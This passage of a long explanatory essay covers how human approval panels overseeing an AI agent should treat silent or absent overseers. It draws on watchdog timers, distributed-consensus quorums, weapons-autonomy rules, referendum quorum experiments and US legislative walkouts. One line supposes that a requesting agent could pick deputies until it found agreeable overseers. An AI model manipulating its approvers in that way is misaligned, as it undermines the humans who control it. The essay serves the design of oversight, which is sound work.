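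Engineers often build this kind of default into a watchdog timer, which stops a machine unless it receives a regular signal that all is well. For an AI agent, the signal could be a permission that expires every 24 hours unless enough overseers renew it. If each of five overseers responds 80% of the time, independently of the others, requiring three renewals would halt the agent needlessly on about 6% of days, or 21 times a year. Requiring only one would do so about once every eight or nine years, but a single careless or compromised overseer could then keep a faulty agent running. The company could accept one renewal on ordinary days and require three after anyone has raised a concern.

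Restarting needs the opposite default. If no one responds, a halted agent should stay halted. Otherwise it will restart by itself while everyone is still asleep.

### Why a slow machine looks like a dead one

Designers of distributed systems, in which many computers work on one task over a network, face a more basic version of the problem. A machine that hasn't answered may have crashed or may be about to answer. Waiting doesn't reveal which is true unless there is a known limit on how long an answer can take.

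In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson considered machines that must all settle on the same yes or no. In their model, every message to a working machine eventually arrives, but it may take any length of time. They proved that if even one machine might crash, no deterministic method can both rule out contradictory decisions and guarantee that the machines will decide.

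The proof begins by showing that some starting positions leave the result open. If all the machines initially vote no, the result is no, and if all vote yes, it is yes. If the initial votes always fixed the result, then switching the votes from no to yes one machine at a time would reach a point where a single machine's vote changed the result. But if that machine crashed before sending anything, the others would see the same messages in both cases and have to reach the same result. So at least one of the starting positions just before and after that switch could lead to either result.

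Fischer, Lynch and Paterson then show that an unlucky order of messages can keep the machines from ever reaching a decision. If one machine's next step would decide the result, the others can't keep waiting for it, because the machine may have crashed, and they can't safely go ahead without it, because the machine may only be slow.

The theorem still allows practical systems to work most of the time. Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that agreement is possible if delays eventually stay within some limit. Systems built on this result never reach contradictory decisions, and they finish once delays stay within that limit.

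An approval panel usually has one server that counts the votes, so the panel can always reach a decision by applying its default at the deadline. The theorem doesn't forbid that, but a missed deadline still doesn't show whether an overseer is slow or absent.

### Quorums and why silence is never a vote

Distributed systems commonly require a decision to win a majority of all the machines, counting silent ones in the total. With 2f + 1 machines, the system can lose f of them and still have the f + 1 it needs. Any two groups of f + 1 share at least one machine, because two separate groups would need 2f + 2 machines. If each machine votes only once, two contradictory decisions therefore can't both win a majority.

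Counting silence as a yes would remove this protection. If a network fault split five machines into a group of three and a group of two, neither group would hear from the other. Each could then take the other's silence as consent, and the two groups could approve contradictory requests.

Counting silence as a no is also unsafe. A machine may have voted yes just before its connection failed, and others may already have acted on that vote. If the rest recorded a rejection, the system would hold contradictory records. A missing message therefore counts as neither a yes nor a no. The group of three can continue, while the group of two has to wait.

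These systems give up the guarantee of an answer. If three of the five machines are unreachable, nothing happens until one returns. The equivalent for an approval panel is a request with no deadline.

Machines can also fail by sending false or contradictory messages, through a bug or because an attacker controls them. Suppose up to f of N machines may be faulty in this way. The system can't wait for more than N − f answers, because the faulty machines may stay silent. But the silent machines may be honest and slow, and all f faulty machines may be among those that answered. Any two groups of N − f machines share at least N − 2f members, and at least one of these must be honest to prevent contradictory decisions. So N − 2f must be greater than f, which requires at least 3f + 1 machines. Tolerating one faulty machine takes four machines, with three needed for a decision.

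Unlike these machines, honest overseers can disagree, but the same reasoning can still help to size a panel. Suppose up to f overseers may be compromised and up to s honest ones may be absent. The threshold M must be at least 2f + 1 to ensure that honest approvals always outnumber compromised ones. The panel needs M + f + s members, or at least 3f + s + 1, so that a good action can still pass when the compromised overseers refuse to cooperate. A threshold of three on a panel of five is just enough for one compromised overseer and one absence, provided the remaining three recognise a good action.

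### Deadlines and late responses

A deadline is a guess about when waiting stops being worthwhile. Let B be the expected benefit of getting an answer instead of applying the default, and c the loss from each hour of delay. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the hourly rate at which answers arrive is greater than c ÷ B.

That rate falls over time, because the people who were going to answer have mostly done so. Suppose 80% of overseers answer after an average of one hour and the other 20% never answer. If answer times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an overseer who has been silent for t hours will still answer is

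0.8e⁻ᵗ ÷ (0.8e⁻ᵗ + 0.2).

This is 60% after one hour and 17% after three. Since the average answer takes an hour, the same expression gives the hourly rate. If one overseer's answer is worth $2,000, the best deadline depends on the cost of delay.

| Cost of delay per hour | Best deadline |
|---|---|
| $10 | 6.7 hours |
| $300 | 3.1 hours |
| $1,000 | 1.4 hours |

B compares an answer with the default, so a good default justifies a shorter deadline. A single deadline for every request will be too short for some and too long for others.

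A timeout can also be used to replace a silent member, as some distributed systems do. In Raft, a widely used method that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, one machine leads and the others follow. A follower that receives no message from the leader for a set time starts an election, which requires votes from a majority of all members. The timeout can change who leads, but it doesn't settle any question before the group. An approval panel could likewise send the request to a deputy when an overseer is silent, and apply the default only if the deputy is silent too. The company should choose the deputies, because a requesting agent that chose them could keep replacing overseers until it found agreeable ones.

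Some responses will arrive late, because an overseer counted as missing may only have been slow. Raft numbers each leader's term, and machines reject messages from earlier terms, so a leader that was cut off can't resume issuing commands after it has been replaced. Similarly, a late approval should have no effect on a request that has already closed. If the action still seems useful, the agent can submit a new request with current facts.

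A late objection can't change the count, but it may show that the action was harmful, so it should start a review and, where possible, a reversal. If the action hasn't run yet, the software can hold it. Approvals should also expire, so that a delayed program doesn't carry out a deletion on Friday that the panel approved on Monday.

An overseer may respond almost exactly at the deadline. The server should judge lateness by its own clock and record one final result. Otherwise, the overseer could see "approved" on a phone while the agent receives a denial.

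### Weapons that lose contact

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon system to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The directive has no separate rule for lost communications, so a system that can't meet those limits while its link is down must end the engagement.

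That allows a weapon to continue without contact if it stays within its limits, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. The directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to minimise failures and their consequences. But it adds that this doesn't mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets", so stopping isn't automatically the safe state here.

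The previous version, as amended in 2017, explicitly required the Department of Defense to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications failed, they wouldn't select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version still defines semi-autonomous weapons as ones intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, but drops the separate rule on failed communications.

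The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would put the old rule into law and extend it to autonomous weapons. If a weapon lost contact, its list of targets would be frozen, but it could still engage those already on the list. This would be a military disadvantage because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), people expect autonomous weapons to be useful precisely where communications are degraded or denied.

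The directive may soon change or may already have changed. The 2023 version was the latest when the Congressional Research Service updated its primer in March 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum that June ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that weakened operators' ability to exercise judgment.

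The existing directive allows something close to fail-open for defence against sudden attacks. An operator-supervised weapon can engage incoming missiles without waiting for permission, though the operator can stop it. The people it defends could die if it had to wait for an answer.

The directive is much stricter about which autonomous weapons the military may build. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Two of the three officials are the same both times. This is three-out-of-three approval with a fail-closed default, so one missing official is enough to hold a weapon back. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department must tell Congress about any waiver.

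## Experiments and referendum records on abstention and quorums

People, unlike sensors, may act differently once they know how a rule treats silence. Voting theory predicts that a participation quorum gives opponents a reason to stay away, that an approval quorum gives them less reason or none, and that people who know little leave the decision to those who know more. Researchers have tested these predictions on paid volunteers, and referendums provide evidence from real voters.

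### Two quorums in the laboratory

Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, report a new experiment and summarise one that they published in 2016.

The 2016 experiment put participants in groups of nine for 48 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone drew a ball that placed them on the side of change or the status quo. The odds of drawing change ranged from three in nine to six in nine. Participants knew the odds but not what the others had drawn. According to the study's appendix, *The mathematics of the pivotal voter model with quorum requirements*, everyone on the winning side earned 600 points, worth €30, whether or not they had voted. Voting cost a random amount between 0 and 100 points. Participants named the most they would pay to vote before learning the cost, and the computer cast their vote if the cost did not exceed that amount. Each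 person took home their average earnings from ten randomly chosen rounds, plus €5.

Some rounds had no quorum rule. In the others, change needed a majority and either at least four votes in total (the participation quorum) or at least three yes votes (the approval quorum). The researchers chose these numbers to make the two quorums almost equally strict. Only two of the 55 possible vote counts give different results. Three yes votes with no votes against pass only under the approval quorum, while a tie at two votes each can pass only under the participation quorum, by a coin toss. So if turnout differs between the two quorums, it is probably because they give people different incentives to vote.

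Both quorums lowered turnout, and the participation quorum lowered it significantly more. Both also made it far more common for the status quo side to boycott, meaning to offer nothing for a vote.

The pivotal-voter model predicts this pattern if it allows for mistakes. If each person has a two-in-three chance of favouring change and makes about as many mistakes as participants did without a quorum, opponents in the model vote 75% of the time with no quorum, 33% with the approval quorum and 1% with the participation quorum. The result fits less well with Maniquet and Morelli's model, which assumes that voting costs nothing, whereas voting here cost up to €5.

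### Paying people to vote

Many people vote out of duty, even if they doubt that their vote will matter. To represent this sense of duty, the later experiment paid everyone 25 points for voting, which covered the cost of voting about a quarter of the time. A win was now worth 425 points, or €25.50. The participants were 216 students at Heidelberg University, in 24 groups of nine.

Each group played some rounds without a quorum and some with one of three quorums, with eight groups per quorum. Two of the quorums were the same as before. The third was a rejection quorum, under which four no votes block the change even if five people vote yes.

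The table shows how often opponents of change voted, followed by how often supporters did.

| Chance that each person favours change | No quorum | Participation quorum of four | Approval quorum of three | Rejection quorum of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 9 | 66%, 31% | 39%, 40% | 58%, 33% | 63%, 27% |
| 4 in 9 | 67%, 46% | 40%, 57% | 64%, 46% | 68%, 35% |
| 5 in 9 | 46%, 67% | 25%, 69% | 43%, 69% | 61%, 53% |
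| 6 in 9 | 31%, 66% | 20%, 76% | 31%, 69% | 43%, 61% |

Average turnout across the four rows was about 56% with no quorum, 48% with the participation quorum and 55% with the approval quorum. The participation quorum, which was meant to guarantee turnout, reduced it by about eight percentage points.

Boycotts explain much of the drop. The paper's regression implies that, halfway through a session with a participation quorum, a typical opponent offered nothing for a vote about 32% of the time when they expected to be in a clear minority, and about 18% of the time when they expected to be in a clear majority. With an approval quorum or no quorum, the figure was about 2% or less. Boycotters gave up money, because a vote that cost 10 points earned 25.

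#### Did approval quorums do as well as predicted?

Opponents of change voted less overall under an approval quorum, but not in the way the model predicted. The model predicted that the quorum would matter only when supporters of change had a clear majority, and that opponents' turnout would then fall from 85% to 68%. In the laboratory, their turnout in that case stayed at 31%. Opponents voted noticeably less only when they expected to have a clear majority, perhaps because they thought supporters would miss the quorum anyway.

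Paying participants to vote probably caused the improvement over 2016. The researchers adjusted the prize to keep the two experiments comparable, but the participants were different people, and eight groups per quorum is a small sample.

The model was badly wrong about who votes when there is no quorum. It predicted that people in the minority would vote more often than people in the majority, because each of their votes is more likely to matter. When each voter had a three-in-nine chance of favouring change, the predicted turnout was 85% for supporters and 72% for opponents. Actual turnout was 31% for supporters and 66% for opponents, so most people who expected to lose did not vote.

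For an approval panel, this may be the most worrying number in the experiment. An overseer who thinks a request is dangerous, but expects colleagues to approve it, may not bother to object even under a rule that gives silence no advantage. A company could hide the running count until the deadline so that early approvals don't discourage later objections. This would also make a strategic boycott harder to time, although opponents could no longer see when a small group of supporters was about to win.

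#### How often the minority won

From these voting rates, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues calculated how often each rule would give the side with fewer members a win.

| Real balance in the group | No quorum | Participation quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against change, 3 for | 11% | 16% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 against, 4 for | 34% | 39% | 30% | 19% |
| 4 against, 5 for | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
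| 3 against, 6 for | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

The participation quorum makes a minority win more likely in every row. In the first two rows, change passes even though most of the group opposes it, which is the error Maniquet and Morelli warned about.

The approval quorum raises the status quo's chance of winning by four percentage points in every row. Averaged over the four rows, minorities win as often with the quorum as without it, but they pass changes less often and block them more often. A company makes a stronger version of this trade when it chooses a fail-closed default.

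The rejection quorum is the only one of the three that brought more opponents to the vote. When each person had a five-in-nine chance of favoring change, opponents' turnout rose from 46% to 61%, while supporters' turnout fell from 67% to 53%. A company that wants to hear objections could copy this by letting a set number of noes block an action. The drawback is serious on closely divided panels, where the rule blocks a change more than half the time even when five of nine people want it.

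### How high the quorum is

The laboratory quorum of four out of nine was fairly low. Hizen (2015), in *A Referendum Experiment with Participation Quorums*, tested seven quorum levels and made voting free, so the only sensible reason to abstain was to keep turnout below the quorum. If too few people voted, neither side won and everyone received a middling payoff.

Everyone voted when the quorum was small. When it was large, people who expected to be in the majority still voted, but those who expected to be in the minority tended to stay away. The minority then rarely won outright, but the vote often failed because turnout was too low.

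If an approval panel escalates a request when too few overseers answer, those who expect to lose have a similar reason to stay silent. In Hizen's model, full turnout is hard to achieve when the quorum requires everybody, because anyone who expects to lose can invalidate the result by not voting.

### Leaving the decision to people who know more

Abstention can also help a group, according to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory of the swing voter's curse. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2009) reports the first laboratory test. A jar held nine white balls and three coloured ones, which were either all red or all yellow, and a small committee voted on the colour. Members who drew a coloured ball knew the answer, and the rest learned nothing from their draw.

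In this setup, the committee is right more often if uninformed members abstain. Suppose seven people play, red and yellow are equally likely, each person has a one-in-four chance of drawing a ball that reveals the colour, and the informed vote correctly. If the uninformed abstain, the committee is right whenever at least one person saw a coloured ball and half the time otherwise, or 93% of the time overall. If the uninformed guess, it is right only 76% of the time.

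The participants behaved as if they understood this. They adjusted only partly, and some adjusted more than others, but turnout, margins of victory and the quality of decisions all closely matched the theory's predictions.

The experiment also varied the number of partisans, who always voted for one colour. An uninformed voter should then sometimes vote for the other colour, to cancel a partisan's vote and leave the decision to informed voters. The same could happen on a panel with an automated reviewer that approves almost everything. A generalist who votes no to offset that reviewer may be acting sensibly, but the vote will be recorded as an objection to the request.

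These results support leaving abstentions out of the count when overseers differ in expertise. However, the participants could tell with certainty whether they were informed, and an overseer reviewing a database deletion has no equivalent signal.

### Turnout in real referendums

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2014), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, studied referendums in European Union countries from 1970 to 2007. Abstention was significantly higher in referendums with participation quorums, but not in those with approval quorums. The results of the 2016 experiment match only the first finding, while those of the later experiment match both.

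Referendum records cover real voters and real stakes, but governments don't assign quorums at random. Vorobyev and colleagues list Bulgaria, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia as requiring 50% turnout in national referendums. Several of these countries also have low turnout in ordinary elections, and a statistical comparison may not fully separate that from the effect of the quorum. An experiment avoids this problem because the same people vote with and without the rule. The effect of participation quorums is hard to dismiss because it appears in both experiments and referendum records.

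The evidence on approval quorums is weaker. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues mention reports of mass demobilisation under these quorums too, so a finding of no average effect doesn't rule out a boycott in a particular campaign.

Boycotts also seem to spread by example. Kouba and Haman (2021) examined votes on removing mayors in 376 Peruvian municipalities, where the removal counted only if half the electorate took part. A mayor's supporters could oppose removal by voting no or by staying home. Strategic calculation in close contests explained much of the choice, as did past experience and what had happened in neighbouring places. On an approval panel, overseers who see a colleague's silence stop a request may learn to block requests the same way.

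### Italy

Italy's constitution lets voters repeal a law by referendum if a majority of the electorate takes part. A yes vote is a vote for repeal, so people who want to keep the law can vote no or try to keep turnout below half.

In Italy's 1974 referendum on repealing the divorce law, opponents of repeal went to the polls and won with 59% on a turnout of about 88%. By 1991, some politicians preferred to encourage abstention. Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader, advised Italians to go to the beach instead of voting on a change to the electoral law, but more than 60% voted and the change passed easily.

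In April 1999, turnout for another electoral question was 49.6%. More than nine in ten valid votes were for repeal, but the law survived. Supporters of repeal complained that the electoral roll included dead people and emigrants who were hard to reach. Such names raise the number of voters needed to reach a quorum, and a departed overseer's name can have the same effect on a panel.

In 2005, Catholic bishops encouraged Italians to abstain from a referendum on repealing parts of a fertility treatment law, and turnout was about 26%. From 1997 to 2025, the only repeal referendums to reach the quorum were those of 2011, on nuclear power, water services and a legal privilege for ministers.

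#### The votes of June 2025

On 8 and 9 June 2025, Italians voted on five referendum questions. Four, promoted by the trade union confederation CGIL, would have strengthened workers' protections, such as those against unfair dismissal. The fifth would have cut the residence requirement for citizenship from ten years to five for most foreigners from outside the EU.

The main parties in the governing coalition encouraged abstention. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to a polling station but didn't take any ballots, so she was present without adding to the turnout. About 30% of the electorate voted, and all five proposals failed. Yes won close to 90% of votes on the labour questions and about 65% on citizenship.

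Italy then held a referendum in March 2026 on a constitutional change to the judiciary. Constitutional referendums in Italy have no quorum, and opponents of the change campaigned for a no vote instead of a boycott.

#### Why boycotts became easier

Low turnout in general has made it easier to defeat a referendum by boycott. About 64% of Italians voted in the 2022 general election. If the same people were likely to vote in a referendum, opponents of repeal would need about half of them to win by voting no. To prevent a quorum, they would need only 22% of them to stay home, because that would reduce turnout from 64% to 50%. At the 1974 turnout of 88%, a boycott would have needed 43% of likely voters.

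Just under half of Italians voted in the European election of June 2024. A referendum with that turnout would fail even if nobody boycotted it.

The same arithmetic applies to a panel of nine with a participation quorum of six. If all nine would otherwise answer, four opponents must stay silent to block a request. If only seven usually answer, two silent opponents are enough, although it would still take four to defeat the request by voting no. Letting the response rate fall therefore makes it easier for a few overseers to block requests without explanation.

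### What a failed quorum leaves unknown

Neither side can claim all of the 70% who stayed away from the June 2025 votes, because the count doesn't record why people abstained. Some were following the governing parties' advice. Others never vote, didn't care about the questions or found them confusing, or supported repeal but thought the quorum was out of reach.

About 36% of the electorate didn't vote in the 2022 election, so perhaps half of the June 2025 absentees were people who usually stay home. This doesn't show what they wanted, or how many of the other absentees were boycotting rather than indifferent.

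On the 2025 labour questions, about a quarter of the whole electorate voted yes, so a little more than a third of the absentees would have had to agree for repeal to have majority support. On citizenship, about 44% of them would have had to. In 1999, around 43% of the electorate voted yes, so about one absentee in seven would have been enough. The 1999 result therefore looks much more like a blocked majority than the 2025 results do, although the quorum invalidated both.

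Surveys could narrow the gap, but people who didn't vote may not have thought much about the question and may invent a view when asked. A company can question a silent overseer directly, but the overseer may also invent a reason afterwards.

Recounting old votes under a new rule is also risky. Denmark, for example, requires yes votes from 40% of the electorate for constitutional amendments. The votes cast in Italy's 1999 repeal referendum would have met that threshold, but under the Danish rule, opponents of the repeal would have had less reason to stay home. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues make a similar point about the 2016 Brexit referendum. Turnout was about 72%, and a petition afterwards called for a rerun with a 75% turnout requirement. With that requirement in place, some Remain supporters would have had a reason not to vote.

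A company choosing a default will probably want to replay its approval logs under each option. The replay is reliable for absences unrelated to the rule, such as sleep or a broken notification. It can mislead about other overseers, who decided whether to answer knowing how the old rule would count them. A trial that alternates between two rules on low-risk requests would give better evidence because it would show how overseers behave under each rule, just as the laboratory experiments had groups play with and without a quorum.

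### A few accountable overseers

Participants in the laboratory experiments were anonymous, earned money when their side won and did not have to explain their choices, so overseers would probably stay silent on purpose less often than the participants did.

These laboratory results understate how often people fail to respond in ordinary settings, because every participant was at a screen and answered in every round. When overseers don't answer an approval request, it is probably usually for a reason the laboratory excluded, such as being away from their screens.

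The payment for voting is the closest thing in these experiments to a duty to respond. With it, the approval quorum no longer increased boycotts, but the participation quorum still did. This suggests that a mild sense of duty is enough to make an approval quorum work well, but not a participation quorum. None of these studies tested a duty enforced by a manager, which is stronger than a payment of 25 points.

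A duty on every overseer to vote yes, vote no or abstain by the deadline also makes silence more likely to be a real absence, because most of those who can answer will. An opponent who wants to break a quorum would then have to abstain, which works only if abstentions don't count toward the quorum. But the duty, like a short deadline, may also produce careless answers.

A company can look for strategic silence in its own records, but this is impossible in a referendum with a secret ballot. Suppose an overseer normally misses 20% of requests. Over a year, there are 20 requests where a no vote from this overseer would complete the quorum and let the action through, and the overseer misses ten of them. If those absences were independent and as common as usual, the chance of missing ten or more would be about 1 in 400.

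That would justify a conversation with the overseer, but not an accusation, because requests that divide a panel are often difficult and take longer to read. The company should compare this silence with the overseer's silence on equally difficult requests where a no vote couldn't have completed the quorum. With only nine overseers and a few dozen close votes a year, it may never have enough cases to be sure. Replacing the participation quorum with an approval quorum would remove the incentive to stay silent without anyone having to prove a motive.

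## Legislative history: silent members and walkouts

A legislature is a closer match for an approval panel than a referendum is. It has far fewer members, their names are known, and a clerk records who answers each roll call, whereas nobody can ask each of the millions of Italians who skipped a referendum why they stayed home. Most legislatures also have a participation quorum, and American lawmakers who expected to lose a vote were already breaking quorums in the 1680s.

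Squire (2013) separates two forms of the tactic in *Quorum Exploitation in the American Legislative Experience*. In a disappearing quorum, members stay in the chamber but refuse to answer the roll call, while in a bolting quorum they leave. An overseer who reads a request but doesn't respond is like the silent members, and one who switches off notifications is like those who leave.

### When members break a quorum

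Squire found 52 quorum-breaking walkouts in state legislatures between 1787 and 2012, according to political scientist Matthew Green's summary for Good Authority. The true number is higher. In a court filing, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Thomas R. Phillips* (2025), Phillips, a former chief justice of Texas, counts 59 in Squire's lists and adds several early Texas cases missing from those lists.

Most of these walkouts happened in chambers that need more than a simple majority for a quorum. A majority party with good attendance can supply a quorum of half the members alone, but if the quorum is two-thirds, a party with 60% of the seats needs some of its opponents present, even though it doesn't need their votes. Only Indiana, Oregon, Tennessee and Texas require two-thirds for ordinary business. Ballotpedia's *Noteworthy state legislative walkouts* lists 15 cases from 1924 to August 2025, and 11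 of them happened in those four states, about 30 times as many per state as in the other 46.

Squire found that members often walk out over voting laws, redistricting and other measures that would help the majority win future elections. A party that loses an ordinary vote can hope to win the next election and repeal the law, but it has less reason to accept defeat on a bill that would make winning harder.

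People have disagreed for centuries about whether the power to block a vote by walking out is a fault or a safeguard. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, George Mason said that the fear of a walkout had done good in Virginia by stopping the state from issuing paper money. Gouverneur Morris warned that a small group could do fatal damage by walking out of a national legislature. The convention settled on a simple majority. Texans considered the same arguments and rejected attempts to lower their two-thirds quorum in 1845, 1868 and 1875. A company that sets a high participation quorum gives its overseers the power that Mason defended.

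### How the US House counted silence

The US Constitution makes a majority of each house a quorum. For much of the nineteenth century, the House of Representatives checked for a quorum on a disputed vote by counting the yeses and noes in the roll call. A member could make a speech, demand a roll call and then stay silent when the clerk called his name, and the House would treat him as absent. John Quincy Adams, the former president, refused to answer a roll call in 1832, and by the 1880s members of both parties did so routinely.

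The tactic worked because majorities were narrow. In January 1890, the Republicans held only a few more seats than the quorum of about 165, and illness and travel kept some of them away. The vote to take up a disputed election from West Virginia was about 160 to 3. Nearly all the Democrats stayed silent, so the votes cast fell just short of a quorum.

Thomas Brackett Reed, the Republican speaker, told the clerk to record the names of Democrats who were in the room but hadn't voted. James McCreary of Kentucky denied that Reed had any right to count him as present. Reed answered that he was only stating a fact, and asked whether McCreary denied being present.

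Reed's main argument came from the Constitution, which allows fewer members than a quorum to compel absent ones to attend. That power would be useless if a member brought back to the chamber could still count as absent by keeping quiet. Reed also had a precedent from the other party, as David B. Hill, a Democrat, had counted silent members while presiding over New York's senate in 1883.

The Democrats replied that for a century the House had counted only members who voted. They argued that a quorum meant members taking part in the business, not merely present, and that Reed himself had said much the same in 1880, when he was in the minority. They also objected that a roll call left a written record anyone could check, while Reed's method relied on the word of one partisan. The Republicans, they said, could bring their own members to vote if they had a majority.

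That last reply is strong against a majority party, which can tell its members to turn up, but weaker against the supporters of a request on an approval panel, who have no such control over their colleagues. The complaint about evidence is more relevant to a company, because software can record that an overseer opened a request but not whether they read it.

The House wrote Reed's method into its rules in February 1890. The Democrats dropped it when they regained control, so Reed led the Republicans in refusing to vote, as the Democrats had done when they were in the minority. In 1894 the Democrats adopted a similar rule.

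#### United States v. Ballin

The Supreme Court considered the new count in *United States v. Ballin* (1892), a dispute about import duties on worsted cloth. The House had passed the disputed law by 138 votes to none, with 189 members not voting. Reed had counted 74 of the silent members as present, which brought the total to 212, comfortably more than a quorum.

The court upheld the law unanimously. It held that the Constitution requires a majority to be present but doesn't specify how the House should find out who is there. The House can use any method reasonably related to that purpose, as long as it doesn't ignore a constitutional limit or violate fundamental rights. The court also held that judges should not decide whether the method was wise.

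Reed's rule counted a silent member toward the quorum but not as a yes, so it was not a fail-open rule. Suppose a panel of nine needs a quorum of six and a simple majority. Four overseers vote yes, one votes no and one reads the request without answering. The action fails under the old House practice, which counts only the five who voted toward the quorum, but passes four to one under Reed's rule, which also counts the silent overseer. That overseer can still oppose the action, but only by voting no.

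#### Absences that the new count could not cure

Under the ruling, Reed still couldn't count the other 115 members who didn't vote on the worsted bill, because they weren't in the chamber. A member who wanted to break a quorum now had to leave, and later in 1890 Constantine Kilgore of Texas kicked his way through a locked door to do so.

State legislatures made similar changes to their rules, so members who want to break a quorum now have to leave rather than stay silent. The Texas House, for example, counts any member who is present and refuses to vote. This also makes arrest more useful, because a member whom an officer brings back to the chamber now counts toward the quorum even without voting, which was not the case under the old practice.

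More than a century later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US House let absent members ask a colleague to record both their presence and their vote. When the House passed a large spending law in December 2022, 226 of the 427 members who took part did so by proxy. At most 201 were in the room, fewer than the 216 needed for a majority of the 431 members then serving.

In November 2026, the full federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that this was unconstitutional. The majority opinion in *Texas v. Blanche* (Wilson, 2026) holds that members must be physically present to make a quorum, relying partly on a Supreme Court ruling from more than 125 years earlier. The court upheld an order that stops the federal government from enforcing against Texas the part of the law that covers the treatment of pregnant workers.

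A congressman who sits in the chamber and refuses to give an opinion counts toward the quorum, while one who sends a clear yes or no from home doesn't. That may be the right reading of a constitution that requires members to assemble, but an approval panel needs the opposite rule because its purpose is to have people examine a request. It should count an overseer who sends a considered answer remotely, but not one who has only opened the request.

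### What walkouts have achieved

A walkout can delay a bill, kill it or win concessions. The table compares some of the best-known cases. Most of the figures come from Ballotpedia. The numbers for 1979, when the walkout was in the Texas Senate rather than the House, come from Texapedia.

| Chamber | Members needed | Members away | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate, 1979 | 21 of 31 | 12 | about 5 days | bill died |
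| Texas House, May 2003 | 100 of 150 | more than 50 | about a week | bill died, then passed in a later session |
| Texas Senate, summer 2003 | 21 of 31 | 11 | about a month | bill passed |
| Texas House, May 2021 | 100 of 150 | 67 | 1 day | bill died, then a similar one passed |
| Texas House, July 2021 | 100 of 150 | more than 50 | 38 days | bill passed |
| Oregon Senate, 2023 | 20 of 30 | at least 10 | 43 days | bills passed with concessions |
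| Michigan House, 2024 | 56 of 110 | 55 | 6 days | session ended |
| Minnesota House, 2025 | 68 of 134 | 66 | 22 days | parties shared power |
| Texas House, 2025 | 100 of 150 | more than 50 | 15 days | bill passed |

A walkout's length alone does not explain whether it succeeds. In May 2021, Texas Democrats blocked a voting bill by leaving about an hour and a half before the midnight deadline for passing bills. Starting that July, they stayed away for more than five weeks to try to stop a similar bill, but it then passed.

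#### Delay

A Texas governor can call as many special sessions as he likes, each lasting up to 30 days, so missing one deadline kills a bill only if he gives up on it. In 2003, House Democrats stayed in Oklahoma for a week, until the deadline for passing a redistricting plan had gone by. *Texas Democrats walked out to block the GOP* (Treisman, 2025) reports that the governor then called the legislature back, senators also fled, and the plan passed in the third special session.

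Eleven senators had left, which kept the Senate one short of its quorum. After about a month, one of them went home and the walkout collapsed. A larger group has more families, jobs and hotel bills to worry about, but it can also lose more members before its walkout fails. In 2025, the Republicans had 88 members in the Texas House, so 12 of the 62 Democrats had to attend before it could do business.

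Texas Democrats walked out in 2025 to try to stop a new map that could give Republicans five more seats in Congress. They left on August 3 and restored the quorum on August 18, after the first special session had ended and California had begun to redraw its own map in response. The Texas governor signed the new map on August 29. The US Supreme Court later allowed the state to use it for the 2026 midterms, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The Democrats failed to stop the bill, but they drew national attention to it and encouraged California to retaliate.

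#### Concessions

The Oregon Republicans who walked out in 2023 did better. Democrats had 17 of the 30 Senate seats but needed 20 members present for a quorum, and the constitution required the session to end in late June. With ten days left, the parties made a deal. It kept a gun bill's ban on untraceable firearms but dropped a higher minimum age for buying most guns. It also amended an abortion bill to require that a healthcare provider assess children under 14 who wanted an abortion without telling their parents.

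Minnesota's 2025 dispute was over control of the House. An election had given each party 67 seats, but a court invalidated one Democrat's victory, which gave Republicans a temporary lead of 67 to 66. They planned to use it to elect the speaker, control the committees and refuse to seat another Democrat. The Democrats stayed away for three weeks. The Republicans eventually got the speaker's post but agreed to share control of the committees if the Democrats won the vacant seat, which they did in March.

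In Oregon and Minnesota, the majority stood to gain from an agreement before time ran out. Oregon's Democrats would otherwise have lost other bills as well, and Minnesota's Republicans expected to lose their lead in a special election, whereas Texas's governor could wait.

#### Bills that died

In 1979, twelve Texas senators nicknamed the "Killer Bees" stopped a bill to hold the presidential primary on a separate date. Nine of them hid in a garage apartment in Austin while state police searched for them. The regular session was nearly over, and the lieutenant governor dropped the bill so the Senate could finish its other work. In 2019, Oregon Republicans killed a climate bill with a nine-day walkout, also near the end of a session.

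Michigan's House needed just over half its members for a quorum, and the Democrats had exactly that many seats. In December 2024, all 54 Republicans walked out over minimum wage and sick leave laws, which would break the quorum only if a Democrat was also absent. Democrat Karen Whitsett stayed home, saying that the bills did nothing for her constituents, and the speaker ended the session a few days later. A simple-majority quorum protects a party with a comfortable lead from walkouts, but with a majority this narrow, any one Democrat could help stop the House from acting by staying away.

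Reshanov (2021) points out in *A Texas Politics Explainer* that a quorum break shuts down the whole chamber, while a filibuster delays only one bill. The Texas Democrats who left in 2025 also held up aid for flood victims, and Republicans could blame them for it. This is partly why members go back.

### Attempts to bring members back

#### Arrest

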